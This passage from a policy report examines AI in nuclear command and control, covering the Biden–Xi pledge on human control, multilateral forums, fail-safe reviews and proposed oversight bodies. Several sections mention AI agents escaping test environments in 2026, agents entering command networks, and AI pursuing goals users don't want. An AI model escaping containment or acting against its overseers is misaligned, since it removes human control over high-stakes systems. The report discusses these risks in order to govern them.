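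| May 2024 | A State Department official publicly asks China and Russia to make a similar promise | The request was official and no secret |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva | Beijing had an official channel as well as an unofficial one |
| August 2024 | The dialogue publishes its glossaries | Officials gained a guide to each other's terms |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement | |

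The United States therefore did not need the dialogue to make its half of the statement in 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, point to the earlier US commitment and say they had also argued for the step. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it published the 2022 review, so the idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue as well as from the dialogue to the government.

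If the dialogue had a decisive influence, it would have been on Beijing. Chinese experts could ask their American counterparts what the promise would rule out, then explain it to the foreign ministry without committing anyone. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who helps run the dialogue, thinks the official channel was a poor alternative. He calls the Biden administration's one attempt at AI talks, in Geneva, "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, however, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua describes the Geneva meeting as a cautious but meaningful step.

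If Hass is right, Chinese officials may have learned more from the experts than from the American negotiators. But he has an interest in the dialogue's reputation, and nobody has published a Chinese document or an official's account that would settle the matter. The dialogue probably made the American proposal easier for Beijing to understand, but the public evidence does not establish that it laid the groundwork.

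### What the two presidents promised

The statement rules out letting a machine decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it does not address putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Both countries could therefore keep the promise while using AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response.

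The principle is clear only in the extreme case, although Sun calls it "a clear red line". Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a semi-automated launch system like the Soviet Perimetr, and the missiles launch six hours later, after the leader has died. The statement doesn't settle whether a human controlled that launch. The owner could say that a human made the decision by switching the system on, while its rival could say that nobody controlled the decision when it mattered.

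The statement also doesn't specify how much time or information the human must have. A president with 90 seconds to approve a single recommendation from a machine would still formally be in control. Writing in War on the Rocks a month after the statement, Saltini and Pan pointed out that AI's faults remain even if a human makes the final choice. AI systems can invent facts, are opaque and vulnerable to cyber attack, and may pursue goals their users don't want.

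AI could also start a nuclear war by ordering a conventional attack on nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, where Soviet forces had nuclear weapons they could have used in response. Brookings' commentary on the crisis argues that a ban should therefore also stop AI from ordering conventional attacks on nuclear forces. This extension is sensible, but states would find it much harder to accept because armed forces already use AI to pick conventional targets, and some missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

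The two governments did not set up inspections, agree on definitions or sign a treaty. Biden left office two months after the promise. AI barely came up when President Trump met Xi in October 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that has argued for reaffirming the promise.

The promise required little of either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine with that power. It still has some use, because an officer or engineer in either country who objects to a design can now cite the president's promise, and an official who wants a stricter rule can build on wording both sides have accepted.

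### Where the nine states stand

According to *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on its workshop, all five major nuclear powers except Russia have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. The other four nuclear-armed states have said less, or something different.

| State | Public position | What it leaves open |
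|---|---|---|
| United States | Promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision | How much AI may shape the warning and the advice |
| United Kingdom | Made the same promise in 2022 and also pledges human political control of its weapons | What a warning crew must be able to check |
| France | Joined the American and British promise in 2022 | The same |
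| China | Affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024 | Whether the principle reaches warning and planning |
| Russia | A commander calls replacing the human "currently impractical" | What happens when it becomes practical |
| India | Its 2003 doctrine lets only civilian political leaders authorise retaliation | The role of AI, which the doctrine does not discuss |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority of civilian and military leaders controls the weapons | The role of AI in what those leaders are told |
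| Israel | Neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons | Everything, since it publishes no nuclear policy |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system | Whether a person would still have to give the order |

North Korea's law differs most from the others. The word "automatically" in it may only mean that officers must carry out a standing plan without waiting for Kim Jong Un. Even so, the law shows why a leader who fears being killed first might want officers to obey almost as reliably as a machine would.

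States can also make similar promises in different words. SIPRI (2026) compares where China, India and the United States may each be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control". Judgement can come early, for example when a commander decides to switch a system on, while control suggests that somebody can still stop it afterwards. A person "in the loop" has to act before the system can proceed, whereas a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. A state that promised only human judgement and a person "on the loop" could let a warning system alert the leadership automatically, provided an officer had 30 seconds to cancel the alert, and still claim to have a human in charge.

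### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals that go further than the 2024 statement. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both governments to agree that only a human may start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI autonomously deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

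These proposals add cyber operations, which the 2024 statement left out and which are more likely than a nuclear strike ordered by a machine. However, neither would prohibit a cyber attack on NC3 ordered by a human. The victim would see the same intruder in its warning network whether a human or a machine ordered the attack, and would have the same reason to fear a first strike. A ban on all cyber attacks on NC3 would do more for stability, but it would be harder to agree on because military planners value the option of using them.

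Another problem is that the rules would bind governments, but the agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 belonged to a company. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese command network, the United States would arguably have kept Sisson's rule, because no American official had authorised an attack. China would still have suffered the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Each government would have to require its own developers to contain their agents before its promise meant much to the other.

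Compliance with the rule would also be difficult to verify. China, for example, can't look into an American operations centre to see whether a person approved an attack. Armed forces could keep tamper-resistant records of who authorised each operation, but they would be very unlikely to show them to the state they attacked. The rule would therefore work mostly inside each state, as an order that its own lawyers and commanders could enforce.

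In an earlier paper, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for research on how militaries actually use AI before anyone decides what human control looks like in practice. He also asks how private technology firms and commercial satellite networks change the balance of power, and wants experts from developing countries in both official and unofficial talks.

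Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and the two would handle them differently. The arms control department in China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI and also deals with nuclear weapons and missiles, so it is the obvious department to consider Jiang's paper. According to The Straits Times, the United States has no single equivalent and divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. An American official who supports Sisson's proposal would have to persuade several departments, including the one that runs the cyber operations the proposal would restrict.

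### Forums for many states

Two countries can agree on a rule faster than 190 can, but it would not bind the other seven nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other in minutes, may need such a rule most. Several multilateral forums could extend it to more states, and each forum admits different people.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states with a seat | Companies and academics | What it can produce |
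|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All nine | Accredited groups can follow open meetings and speak at set times, but not vote | Resolutions that don't bind states |
| NPT review conference | The five the treaty recognises | The same | An agreed document, if no state objects |
| P5 consultations | China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States | No seat | Whatever all five accept |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Those the hosts invite and that choose to come | They take part alongside governments | Voluntary declarations |
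| US–China AI dialogue | The United States and China | Only as guests or advisers of a government | Commitments by two governments |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | None officially | They run it | Ideas and publications |

#### The General Assembly

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of bringing AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, were among the few states that voted against it.

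A government that accepts human control can still have reasons to oppose such a resolution. It may not want states without nuclear weapons to judge how its command system works, and voting for the resolution would invite questions that it could answer only by revealing secrets. Some governments also suspect that any resolution on nuclear risk is a step towards one on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war but have no place in the P5 or US–China talks, so a vote is one of the few ways they can put the issue on record.

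#### The NPT conference

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges the five recognised nuclear states to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's members review it about every five years and try to adopt a document by consensus.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The conference still couldn't agree, so a detailed rule on AI would have stood little chance.

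The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that if governments bring AI into nuclear talks, they may link it to existing disputes over nuclear policy, much as Russia has tied arms control with the United States to the war in Ukraine. Carnegie advises policymakers to ask in advance which forum suits the subject, where progress is realistic and who should attend. The risk of linkage is a good reason to start with a small group, though linkage can happen just as easily between two governments.

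#### The P5

Officials from the P5 have met on and off since 2009. In 2015 they published a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. This experience makes the group well suited to defining "human control", and it could use the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries as a starting point for AI terms.

The group's best-known text is the P5 leaders' statement of January 2022, which declares that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It doesn't mention AI, but in it each state promises to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. That promise would cover an AI tool that raised a false alarm or let an intruder forge an order, so the five could discuss AI without negotiating a new mandate.

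Politics is a bigger obstacle than wording. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks after the statement, and later made nuclear threats against the states that helped Ukraine. A joint statement can't restrain a government that finds nuclear threats useful.

#### REAIM

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring companies, researchers and civil society together with governments. Developers can use the summits to explain to officials from dozens of countries how their models fail. But support from the main military powers has weakened. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, to which the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document and China did not. In Spain in February 2026, neither country endorsed the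 document, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

Nuclear weapons were an especially difficult subject in multilateral talks on military AI. At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own political declaration on military AI, which included a clause on human control over nuclear use. It had removed that clause by the time other countries endorsed the declaration in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed on much the same principle, which suggests that it was easier to agree on between two states than among many.

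### The official US–China dialogue

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this remarkable given how fast AI developed in that time. The unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in which Xiao has taken part since it began, kept meeting during this period.

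Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. In July, Hass warned that the two sides had to settle their agenda before meeting to avoid repeating the Biden administration's mistake. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, according to Berkowitz, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

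The American plans for the dialogue cover AI in general. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was not speaking about nuclear weapons, which his department has no authority over, though the phrase resembles the Biden–Xi principle.

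Exchanging test methods could still help reduce nuclear risk. If both countries learn to measure how often an AI agent leaves its permitted area, they can also set limits for agents that work near command networks. Sharing these methods would reveal less about a state's forces than almost anything else its officials could discuss. Trump's attitude is harder to predict. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but in Shenzhen two months later he said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

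### The Shenzhen declaration

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin held a summit on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration on peace. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in that format. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired nine months earlier. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, although Russia stopped taking part in 2023.

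The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has a preamble and four points, which cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined oil products, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. It does not mention AI, cyber attacks, command systems or human control.

In the peace declaration's two sentences on nuclear weapons, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and name no officials. Unlike the P5 text of 2022, which Britain and France also joined, the declaration does not promise to guard against unauthorised or unintended use. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced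 to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for action on disarmament.

The omission of AI is notable because two of the three governments had accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024, so wording was already available. Adding a sentence on the principle would have made this its first joint endorsement by the three largest nuclear powers. Nobody has explained the omission. The leaders may have wanted a short text, or their staffs may never have raised AI in a negotiation about peace and oil.

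China's foreign minister said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, so officials could still put AI on the agenda of the promised dialogue. AI might be an easier subject than warheads. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) notes that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have over 5,000. Beijing sees little reason to accept limits while it is so far behind. A promise to keep humans in control would apply equally to all three countries, whatever the size of their arsenals.

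Perry World House also sees more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear domain than on most other AI or nuclear issues. It points out that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so a rule agreed now could stay relevant for years, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. This argument is more convincing for old command systems than for cyber operations, where a new model can change what an attacker can do within weeks.

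### Those who know and those who decide

The forums with authority over nuclear arsenals do not include the companies that build AI models. Outside experts can take part in REAIM and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but neither can change launch procedures.

Governments have good reasons to keep companies out of nuclear talks. A negotiator can't discuss a weakness in a warning system in front of a firm that sells software to other countries, and a company that helps write a rule may shape it to suit its own products. Edelman notes that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited, in contrast to internet policy, where they have long taken part.

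In practice, some companies gain access informally. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was present at Trump's summits with Xi in May and September, and Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and military satellites, travelled with Trump to Shenzhen. This access depends on the president's favour and leaves no public record of the advice given. It also goes to people with large commercial interests in the outcome instead of to the engineers who test how models fail.

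Talks that exclude AI companies can produce promises that nobody knows how to carry out. For example, officials could promise to keep AI agents out of the other side's command network without knowing whether developers can recognise such a network or stop an agent in time. Perry World House adds that AI's commercial origin helps because some of the industry's standards and testing practices are already public. An agreement can refer to these more easily than to a secret military programme.

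Governments can use outside experts' knowledge without giving them a vote, as they did during the Cold War. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva at their governments' request to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. They reported on what instruments could detect, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations that October. The findings did not resolve the political disagreements, and later data showed that some of them overstated how easily underground tests could be told apart from earthquakes.

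American and Chinese officials could ask engineers and academics from both countries an equally narrow question, such as what records would show that an AI agent had acted without orders. The experts could answer it without access to launch procedures or warning data. The governments would still decide what to promise, but they would know before signing whether either could distinguish a deliberate violation from an accident.

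## Fail-safe reviews and proposals for standing bodies

A fail-safe review is a government's search of its own nuclear systems for faults that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A government can carry one out without a rival's agreement. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including locks that block a weapon until someone enters the right code, and a rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon.

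British and American officials use "fail-safe" to mean that if a weapon fails, it fails safely, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). That meaning is hard to apply to AI. A warhead fails safely if it doesn't explode, but an AI warning tool has no obvious safe way to fail. A false alarm could start a war, and if the tool goes blank in a crisis, the crew may suspect that an attacker has disabled it. Reviewers would have to decide what the tool should do when it breaks before they could check whether it does so.

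### The two American reviews

In the early 1990s, at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, Defence Secretary Richard Cheney chartered a review committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) lists its tasks. The committee was to judge whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a real order on time. It was to consider coded locks for weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile launched by mistake. It also had to look for ways to reduce the risk of war from accidents, misinterpretation, terrorism or an "unexpected technological breakthrough", a phrase broad enough to cover AI.

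The next steps are to give the reviewers access and bring in outsiders. Three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, assisted Kirkpatrick's committee, and five study groups examined subjects such as the weapons and the command system. They took briefings from leading experts outside government, used red teams and considered dissenting views. NTI believes these practices kept the work independent, although the department under review had chartered the reviewers.

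The committee then reported to the government, which has released only a redacted version. A paragraph on reducing risks with China is still entirely secret. The public part recommends stricter standards for vetting nuclear personnel and a crisis communications system for several countries. It also suggests working with Russia to share launch warnings, compile a lexicon of command terms and discuss the early deactivation of forces.

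Follow-up is the hardest step for outsiders to check. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unintended use. NTI found compelling public evidence that the Pentagon carried out one of the committee's specific recommendations, coded devices on ballistic missile submarines, which were in place by 1996 or 1997. Until then, a submarine's crew, acting together, could physically fire without a code from shore. NTI found little public information about the devices for destroying missiles in flight, or about most of the proposed improvements to the command system.

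The committee may not deserve credit for every measure that did follow. At least four of its ideas for reducing risk also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still working. Either the committee or the Pentagon could have borrowed them from the other, or each could have thought of them separately.

In December 2021 Congress ordered a second independent review, to be conducted "in a manner similar" to the first. The Pentagon's 2022 policy document said the review would cover weapons, command systems and the systems that detect and assess an attack. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* said the findings were expected to be published in the summer of 2024. According to NTI, the reviewers finished that year and Congress received a briefing. No public summary is known, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers examined AI, what they recommended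 or whether the Trump administration has acted on any of it. If they did examine AI, they finished well before AI agents began escaping from their test environments in 2026.

More than thirty years passed between the two reviews. Andreasen, who worked on defence policy and arms control at the White House from 1993 to 2001, wants the president to make such reviews regular. A law could help by requiring the defence secretary to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, in secret where necessary. It could also require the secretary to publish how many recommendations the department had accepted, rejected and completed, which would reveal almost nothing useful to an enemy.

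### The British alternative

At a meeting in London in October 2024, British officials opposed an American-style independent review. They told NTI and the European Leadership Network that Britain's own specialists already review its arrangements continuously, and that the United States checks them every year under a 1958 defence agreement. They also argued that Britain, with one nuclear weapon system, has less to examine than the United States, which has many.

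Continuous review suits AI better than a large inquiry once in a generation, because a specialist group can examine a model whenever it changes. Its weakness is that the reviewers may lack independence. Rear Admiral John Gower, who oversaw the British deterrent from 2008 to 2014, was responsible for the annual report on its vulnerabilities, and the group that did the work reported to him. He was confident that the work was comprehensive and independent of policy. But a group that works for the official in charge of the deterrent may find it awkward to tell him that a tool he has championed is unsafe. The officials in London accepted that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", though they feared this would be redundant.

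British ministers currently can't tell Parliament anything about the arrangements. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* suggests that Britain give Parliament and the public more information and put fail-safe on the P5's agenda. SIPRI quotes a February 2025 answer in which the Ministry of Defence said research was under way to identify and reduce the risks of AI in "sensitive applications".

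### Extending reviews to AI

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems largely behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that technologies can be tested adequately. If they don't hold, reviewers would need to examine how a model behaves as well as its specifications, observe how often officers overrule it, and state which failures no available test could rule out.

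Williams also notes that AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. A review that starts in the launch centre could therefore miss most of this influence. Reviewers could instead start with the briefing that a president would receive and work backwards, recording each piece of software that selected, summarised or altered the information. This would produce an inventory of AI in the nuclear system, including tools that an intelligence agency bought for other purposes.

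The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that reviewers also ask whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It recommends repeating the reviews as the technology changes. The commentary followed a July 2026 meeting in Rome at which Nobel laureates and other participants asked for fail-safe reviews and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. A national review could proceed without the definition of "reckless" that a treaty would need.

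The London participants suggested including retired scientists, officers and defence officials, who know the weapons but probably not current AI. Companies and academics could supply that AI expertise. NTI had earlier recommended significant private-sector and scientific input to the second American review, at an appropriate level of classification.

| Contributor | What it could add | What it would probably not see |
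|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Known failures of its model, how it trained the model, what each update changes | Launch procedures, target lists, the limits of the sensors |
| Cybersecurity company | Recent methods of attack, and staff to imitate an attacker on a copy of the system | The working system and its connections to nuclear forces |
| Psychologists and statisticians | Trials of whether crews rely too much on a tool, and limits on what the results prove | The scores of real crews, unless the researchers have clearances |
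| Historians | Patterns in past false alarms, including what people believed at the time | Records of recent alarms |

A developer has an interest in a favorable review of its own product and an unfavorable review of a competitor's, so developers could answer the panel's questions and explain failures but not vote. The panel would also need at least one member who understands AI, has a security clearance and doesn't depend on the companies for income. Few people meet all three conditions, which is a reason to keep a standing panel instead of recruiting a new one for each inquiry.

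### Three kinds of firebreak

Proposals for "firebreaks" to contain an AI failure use the word for different things. The Federation of American Scientists means its rule that a support tool needs fresh approval before it takes on a more sensitive role. The European Leadership Network means barriers that stop a tool from reaching data or functions outside its authorised role. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes automated barriers inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and asks the nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks about them.

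The first two proposals are ordinary engineering and management, and a state could adopt both now. Kimball's is more ambitious and harder to specify. Software can block a command it recognises, such as an order from a model to a missile, but it can't easily recognise escalation, since a model may contribute to escalation just by describing an exercise as an attack. An automated barrier can also fail, or an enemy can trigger it, perhaps to block a legitimate order. It should therefore cover a short list of forbidden actions and leave interpretation to people.

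Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow good practice. He doesn't say who would receive the reports or appoint the auditors. Reporting in secret to a legislative committee would reveal less to an enemy than reporting publicly, and auditors from a national audit office would be more independent than consultants the military hires. Neither secret reports nor national auditors would directly reassure a rival.

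### Who should do what

The European Leadership Network divides duties according to what each party controls. It says governments and international organisations should make and enforce the rules for AI. Developers should provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that others can monitor and halt. States bear the main responsibility in nuclear operations.

This division of duties is sound, but the case of Claude at the Pentagon showed that on a classified network, the duty of stopping a model has to pass from its developer to the armed forces. The developer can build a shutdown mechanism, but only the armed forces can use it there. SIPRI similarly suggests adapting the shutdown commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, so that such a mechanism could prevent unintended or escalatory use of force. A shutdown mechanism suits a tool that recommends targets much better than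 one that watches for missiles.

The Federation's five policy options combine several partial measures:

- explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, which Congress could reinforce through oversight and reporting requirements
- a special testing regime
- priority for less risky uses, with firebreaks
- permanent channels between officials, developers, laboratories and operators
- gradual agreement on norms, without waiting for one comprehensive institution

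Participants in its roundtable also wanted companies to set their own red lines against giving AI launch authority. Setting such limits has become riskier for American suppliers, because the Washington appeals court has treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation. The participants also proposed relying on existing corporate and liability law. The threat of a lawsuit might encourage a developer to contain its agents, but compensation could not make up for a nuclear war.

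SIPRI gives more attention to relations between states. It calls a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic because states lack trust in each other and differ greatly in technology, so it prefers to use existing forums. Within each state, regulators could impose stricter standards on riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems. States that already cooperate strategically could develop common methods for assessing AI risks in their nuclear systems. SIPRI's near-term suggestions include a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry nuclear weapons, so that no state could evade it by calling a platform conventional.

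It also suggests regulating behaviour instead of technology, as Washington and Moscow did in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Naval officers could see whether the other side's ship kept its distance, whatever equipment was on board. A rule that underwater drones must stay a certain distance from missile submarines would be harder to police, because a state would have to reveal that it knew where the submarine was.

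### Four designs compared

These proposals imply four kinds of permanent body. A national review panel would examine a state's whole nuclear system. At a joint testing centre, one country's armed forces, laboratories, developers and academics would test particular tools together. An information clearing house would collect and share incident reports, definitions and test methods. An international agency would inspect AI developers, and perhaps governments, on behalf of many states.

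| Design | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed | Authority | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National review panel | High for members with clearances | Moderate, since the government chooses them | Slow; the second US review ended about three years after Congress ordered it | Advice, unless a law requires an answer | High, because they have no part in it |
| Joint testing centre | High for its cleared staff, partial for developers | Weak if the military command buying the tool runs it | Fast once it exists | Strong if no tool can enter service without passing | High for a national centre, low for a shared one |
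| Information clearing house | Low; it has only what members send | Good if no single member controls it | Potentially hours for an alert | None | Moderate, since each side decides what to send |
| International agency | Very low for nuclear command | High on paper, though members set its budget | Slow; states must negotiate a treaty | Possibly strong over companies, weak over arsenals | Low at present |

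The national panel is the easiest body to start, and it could order the inventory that any other body would need. Its advice would soon be outdated without a testing centre to follow each model. The centre would do the most to keep a bad tool out of a warning system, provided that someone other than the purchasing command could refuse approval. The people who would have to establish the centre would dislike that power.

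A clearing house has the weakest powers but could include rivals. At the end of 1999, governments feared that a date error in old software, the "millennium bug", might disrupt missile warning. Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado to watch shared warning data over the New Year. The arrangement lasted a few weeks and worked because it had a narrow purpose and an end date. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a permanent warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

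Rivals have also shown some interest in discussing national reviews. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the networks promoting these reviews have held workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, and issued a statement with Beijing's Grandview Institution in 2026. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group asked the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures at the 2026 treaty review conference. Chinese or Pakistani experts who attend a workshop don't commit their governments to a review, but either government could conduct one without admitting inspectors.

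### The argument over an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, is best known for checking that states without nuclear weapons don't divert civil nuclear material to bombs. Operators declare what they hold, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity.

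Critics answer that AI has no equivalent of those kilograms. In a background paper for the Federation, Ankit Panda adds that states without nuclear weapons received benefits for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including access to civil nuclear technology. Panda thinks it would be hard to find a similar exchange for AI between countries that have the best systems, those that nearly have them and those that don't. According to a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, the comparison also overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still disputed.

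Defenders of the analogy reply that an agency could count computer chips. Very few factories make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help a great deal. The IAEA's threshold in kilograms is also less exact than it looks. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled state could make a bomb with about a kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA has been useful even with a debatable threshold, so an AI agency might be too.

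The defenders' best historical argument is that the IAEA did not start with its present powers. Comprehensive inspections in most countries came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them, and in 1997 states agreed on a model for wider inspection rights. Critics who compare today's IAEA with current AI diplomacy are setting a high standard for a first attempt. But the agency took decades to gain these powers, and AI models change within months.

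The IAEA analogy has a more basic limit for nuclear stability. The IAEA doesn't inspect the warheads or command systems of nuclear-armed states, so a copy of it wouldn't inspect AI in those systems either. Counting chips would also miss a small model that classifies radar tracks, because engineers could train it on ordinary equipment. An agency might still reduce one nuclear risk by checking whether developers can keep their AI agents out of other people's networks. Inspectors would do this in companies' laboratories, where they would be more likely to get access than in a missile warning centre.

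### What American and Russian laboratories achieved

The weapons laboratories provide the closest precedent for technical work between nuclear rivals. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the power of underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Soviet weapons laboratories could barely pay their staff, and both governments feared that nuclear material or expertise would leak abroad. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian laboratories visited each other's sites, including Sarov, the closed city where Soviet scientists had designed their first bomb.

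The scientists began with basic research that revealed no weapon designs. In 1993 teams from Los Alamos and Sarov conducted joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields. The following year the laboratories started a programme to protect nuclear material, while a parallel programme between the two governments was moving slowly. American laboratories hired Russian institutes to develop and install equipment such as radiation detectors, cameras and systems for tracking material. By the end of 1994 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had new protection for a building that held highly enriched uranium, and work at many other sites followed.

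The laboratories also found a way to check a secret without revealing it. An "information barrier" surrounds an instrument that measures a sealed container. A computer compares the measurement with an agreed value, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors in 2000, and engineers at Sarov demonstrated another in 2009. Governments could try the same with AI by having a sealed computer run an agreed test on a secret model and report only whether it passed.

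The difficulties of nuclear inspection would also carry over to AI. Each side has to trust that the other hasn't tampered with the instrument, and that the object being inspected is what the other side says it is. A government could present a safe model for the test and install a different one. The United States, Russia and the IAEA spent six years, from 1996 to 2002, developing methods for inspecting material from dismantled weapons, but no routine inspections followed.

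Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, collected the participants' accounts in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). He and his colleagues attribute much of their success to personal trust between scientists. But they were describing their own work, and nobody can know how much material would have disappeared without it. The new locks, detectors and records are firmer evidence of what the work achieved, because they don't depend on the scientists' opinions of each other.

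The cooperation ended because of politics, not because the technical work had failed. Security services on both sides restricted visits from the late 1990s, and Russia came to resent being an aid recipient. The main agreement behind the American assistance expired in 2013, and a narrower arrangement replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department cut back contacts, and that December Russia ended most joint work on securing nuclear material on its territory. In October 2016 Moscow suspended a three-year-old agreement on nuclear research, citing American sanctions.

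A smaller exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and covered subjects such as protecting nuclear material. It ended sooner, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

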